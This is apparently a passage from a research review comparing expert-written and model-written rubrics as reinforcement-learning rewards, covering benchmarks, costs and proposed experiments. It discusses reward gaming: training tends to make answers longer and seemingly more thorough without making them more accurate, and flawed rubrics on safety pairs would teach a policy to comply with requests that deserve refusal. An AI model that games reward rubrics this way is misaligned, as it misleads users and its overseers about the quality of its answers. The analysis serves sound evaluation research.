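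The same rubric also penalises good behaviour, because all five criteria with negative points describe things a reply should do, such as not downplaying the urgency. A reply that met all ten criteria would gain 17 points and lose 17, for a total of 0. This mistake may be common, because physician-written replies averaged −0.035 under Qwen's rubrics and 0.366 under the physicians' own. Compute as Teacher avoids the problem because all its criteria have the same positive weight.

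Experts also supply the right values. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *FinAutoRubric*, compared generated rubrics with expert ones on three benchmarks of financial research. They counted an expert criterion as covered only if a generated criterion asked for the same thing and expected the same value. The simplest method asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a rubric in a single call:

| Benchmark | Covered by single-call rubrics | Covered by FinAutoRubric |
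|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 32.5% | 60.8% |
| FrontierFinance | 32.9% | 40.7% |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 46.4% | 80.8% |

When Lee and colleagues ignored the values in the criteria, the five simpler methods they tested covered 47% to 95% of the expert criteria. So those methods often identified what to check without the correct answer. A response can meet a criterion such as "states the company's debt ratio" even if the ratio it gives is wrong.

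In FinAutoRubric, the rubric writer looks up or calculates each value, and a model from a different company reopens every source and repeats every calculation. Compute as Teacher can also produce a criterion with a specific dose, but the dose comes from an anchor built from the policy's own rollouts, not from a source that can be checked.

Lee and colleagues also found confirmed errors in some expert rubrics. Three in-house analysts compared expert and FinAutoRubric rubrics for 45 questions without being told which was which, and preferred FinAutoRubric in 107 of 135 judgments. This suggests that departing from an expert's rubric isn't always a mistake, though a comparison by outside analysts would be more convincing.

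### Why both results could be true

One explanation is that training needs a reward that is right on average, while *RubricBench* counts every wrong choice. Suppose a group contains two rollouts and the rubric scores the better one higher with probability q. The advantages are +1 and −1, so the better rollout's expected advantage is:

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

A good human rubric, at 85% accuracy, is right 70 percentage points more often than it is wrong. At 60% accuracy, the difference is 20 points, so the signal is weaker but still in the right direction. If the errors are independent, the 60% rubric needs about 23 times as many comparisons to give an equally reliable signal, and a long training run makes a great many comparisons.

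There is reasonable evidence that training can improve a model even when the rewards are noisy. Training on majority votes improved a model on competition problems even though the vote was usually wrong, and in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments a weak judge still produced most of the improvement. In *RubricArmor* (2026), every kind of generated rubric improved all three policies on two benchmarks, although the method's own refined rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures.

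Averaging doesn't help with systematic errors, though. On the safety pairs, accuracy of 25–39% gives an expected advantage between −0.50 and −0.22, so more training would teach the policy to comply more reliably. A policy could have a good average score on HealthBench despite this kind of damage on a small share of prompts.

#### Pairs chosen to mislead

*RubricBench* selected difficult examples. Some have complicated instructions, and in others the worse answer is at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. *RubricBench* also kept examples on which model judges had made at least two reasoning errors. This explains why GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek scored about 40% without a rubric, well below chance.

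Model-written rubrics do much better on less selective sets of answers. Lee and colleagues had eight models answer each finance question, then measured how similarly the generated and expert rubrics ranked the answers. For the single-call rubrics, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was between 0.49 and 0.58. Ignoring ties, this means the generated and expert rubrics ordered 74–79% of answer pairs the same way, calculated as (1 + τ)/2.

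This is the best evidence that selection explains part of the conflict, but it probably overstates how well self-generated rubrics work. GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than a 4-billion-parameter anchor. The eight models also differ a lot in ability, so their responses are easier to rank than eight rollouts from one policy, which are closer in quality.

The selection of misleading pairs can't explain the whole gap, because human rubrics reached 73–85% on the same pairs. Training with rubrics also tends to produce pairs much like the ones *RubricBench* selected, because it makes answers longer and seemingly more thorough without making them more accurate. Self-generated rubrics may therefore work well early in training and less well later. The length limit in Compute as Teacher removes one of the misleading cues, which may be part of why its rubrics held up.

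#### Different material for the rubric writer

The judges in *RubricBench* wrote their rubrics from the instruction alone, while the anchor in Compute as Teacher writes its rubrics using an answer merged from eight attempts. Llama learned more from rubrics based on this merged answer than from rubrics based on the question alone.

This accounts for only a little of the conflict. The human annotators also worked from the instruction alone, so a lack of material can't explain why the models did worse than the annotators. A merged answer also might not help with the SQL request. If most of the rollouts attempted a complete converter, the merged answer probably would too, and an anchor that isn't given the request couldn't flag it as impossible.

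#### Easy gains and a small experiment

Small models may have so much room for improvement that almost any sensible reward helps. The Gemma results support this, since a very crude reward, matching the merged answer, raised Gemma's score to 0.39, the same score it reached with the physicians' rubrics. If the experiment can't distinguish a crude reward from an expert one, a tie between two kinds of rubric is weak evidence that they are equally good. Llama is an exception to the idea that almost any sensible reward helps small models, because the same crude reward made it much worse.

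The comparison also covers just three models and uses GPT-4o as the judge throughout. Gemma's 0.04 lead could shrink or disappear if the researchers repeated the training.

#### An experiment that could decide

The easiest useful test requires no training. Physicians could compare a few hundred pairs of saved HealthBench rollouts, each pair from the same prompt, and pick the better rollout in each. Researchers could then count how often each kind of rubric scores that rollout higher. Half the pairs should be chosen at random and half with *RubricBench*'s filters. Dhole and Agichtein's correlations can't substitute for this test because they compare scores across different questions, while GRPO compares only answers to the same question.

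Researchers could then train several copies of each model on the physicians' rubrics, on the anchor's rubrics and, as a control, on rubrics from other prompts. Physicians would compare the final replies without any rubric. If the anchor's rubrics fail mainly on the misleading pairs, the policies should differ more late in training, as the replies become more polished. If the mismatched rubrics also produce most of the improvement, the tie on HealthBench mostly reflects easy gains. The test set should also include requests that deserve a refusal or have no answer, since an average over ordinary medical questions would hide failures on those requests.

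### The cost of expert rubrics

The physicians in Zheng and colleagues' study spent 10 to 20 hours on each case, including review. At that rate, 4,000 training prompts would take 40,000 to 80,000 hours, or 20 to 40 years of full-time work for one person. HealthBench-style rubrics would take less time, because each case in the study has 30 criteria and the hours include writing the case itself. But the study's budget of 1.6 million yuan works out at only 32 to 64 yuan an hour, and physicians in many countries would cost far more.

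A self-generated rubric requires two extra calls to a small model. Judging costs roughly the same whoever wrote the rubric, and the amount can be trivial. Rao and Callison-Burch spent about $12 on judging in a run that drew on 402 prompts with about 3,000 expert-curated criteria. Writing those criteria almost certainly cost much more than applying them, but researchers can reuse expert rubrics in every later training run and in evaluation, while Compute as Teacher's anchor writes new ones each time.

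### Using less expert time

In *RubricBench*, CheckEval had the best recall, though it was only 54%. CheckEval has a model expand general criteria that people selected, so the result suggests that a small amount of human guidance helps, even when experts don't write every rubric.

#### Examples from similar questions

Dhole and Agichtein's method shows the rubric-writing model physicians' rubrics for the 20 training questions most similar to the one at hand. With these examples, scores from Qwen3-14B's rubrics had a correlation of 0.55 with scores from physicians' rubrics, up from 0.43 with no examples. Twenty random examples raised the correlation only to 0.47, so the choice of examples matters. Fine-tuning the model on physicians' rubrics gave 0.46, no better than random examples.

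The rubrics also became more repetitive. In the labour example, one criterion rewards advice to transfer the patient and another penalizes leaving it out, so the same point counts twice. Qwen models with 8 billion parameters or fewer often failed to produce rubrics in the required format, which is a more practical obstacle for Compute as Teacher. That format is more complicated than a plain list of criteria, though, so the anchors in Compute as Teacher may have an easier task.

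#### Principles and occasional repairs

In Lee and colleagues' method, experts write general principles for good financial research and screen a bank of 200 common tasks, for which models have drafted reusable criteria. Models then write and check the rubric for each question, and a person steps in only when a run fails.

Coverage of the expert criteria on BigFinanceBench fell from 60.8% to 56.0% without the task bank, and to 41.9% without the reviews of the first draft. The reviews, which another model carried out, therefore contributed more than the bank did, although the experts' principles still guided the models in both tests. The process is slow, with time budgets that allow up to 110 minutes per question, but this is computer time, and many questions can run in parallel. Lee and colleagues haven't used the rubrics as training rewards.

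#### A hundred graded examples

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), from the investment company Vanguard, used expert guidance in training. Experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained what made each one good or bad. The researchers turned these explanations into one rubric with four weighted criteria: keeping the user's intent, keeping important names and numbers, being specific, and being well formed. They checked the rubric against the experts' grades before using it.

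They then used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B to rewrite queries. The reward combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer.

| Method | Answer in top 3 results | Answer in top 10 results |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, not rewritten | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| Trained on simple success or failure | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Trained on a graded search measure | 71.9% | 82.0% |
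| Trained on the search measure and expert rubric | 73.6–74.0% | 83.9% |

The gain over using the original question is about 2 points. It seems to be real, since two judge models not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher. The paper's headline improvement of up to 6% is relative to a method that did worse than leaving the question unchanged.

The experiment is weaker evidence for expert guidance than the paper's title implies. The questions come from a general-knowledge dataset with known answers, so a program could check much of the result. More importantly, the researchers didn't train on a rubric that a model wrote without the experts, so the experts' contribution is unknown. Any capable model might propose a criterion like "Preserve the user's intent". Bansal and colleagues also warn that a blind spot in a few experts' judgments would affect every reward.

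#### Audits and comparisons between models

Experts can also check rubrics instead of writing them. For example, experts approved 84% of the criteria that Goel and colleagues had extracted from papers. This works well for catching false or irrelevant criteria, but a reviewer who reads only the finished list may not notice missing ones.

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, replace part of that check with a comparison between models. A stronger and a weaker model answer each question, and a judge applies every criterion to both sets of answers:

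edge = share of the stronger model's answers that meet the criterion − share of the weaker model's answers that meet it

If 40% of the stronger model's answers and 70% of the weaker model's answers meet a criterion, the criterion's edge is −0.3. Rubricon removes any criterion with an edge below −0.1. It might therefore have removed the SQL rubric's demand for full coverage if more of the stronger model's answers than the weaker model's stated that the task was impossible. If both models' answers contained the same false claim, Rubricon would keep the criterion.

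Rubricon's rubrics agreed with expert rubrics 9% better than those of the best competing generator, and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on them scored 4.5% higher on HealthBench than one trained on another generator's rubrics. Both comparisons are with other generators, so they don't show how close training on Rubricon's rubrics comes to training on physicians' criteria. Rubricon also needs one model known to be better than another, a requirement Compute as Teacher was designed to avoid. Experts who have time can contribute notes, model answers or sample rubrics for the first draft.

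With a limited budget, it would make sense to have people write the rubrics for requests that should be refused or can't be fulfilled, because model-written rubrics often favour the wrong answer there. Models could write the rest, and experts could audit a sample. None of these studies has trained a policy on such a mixture.
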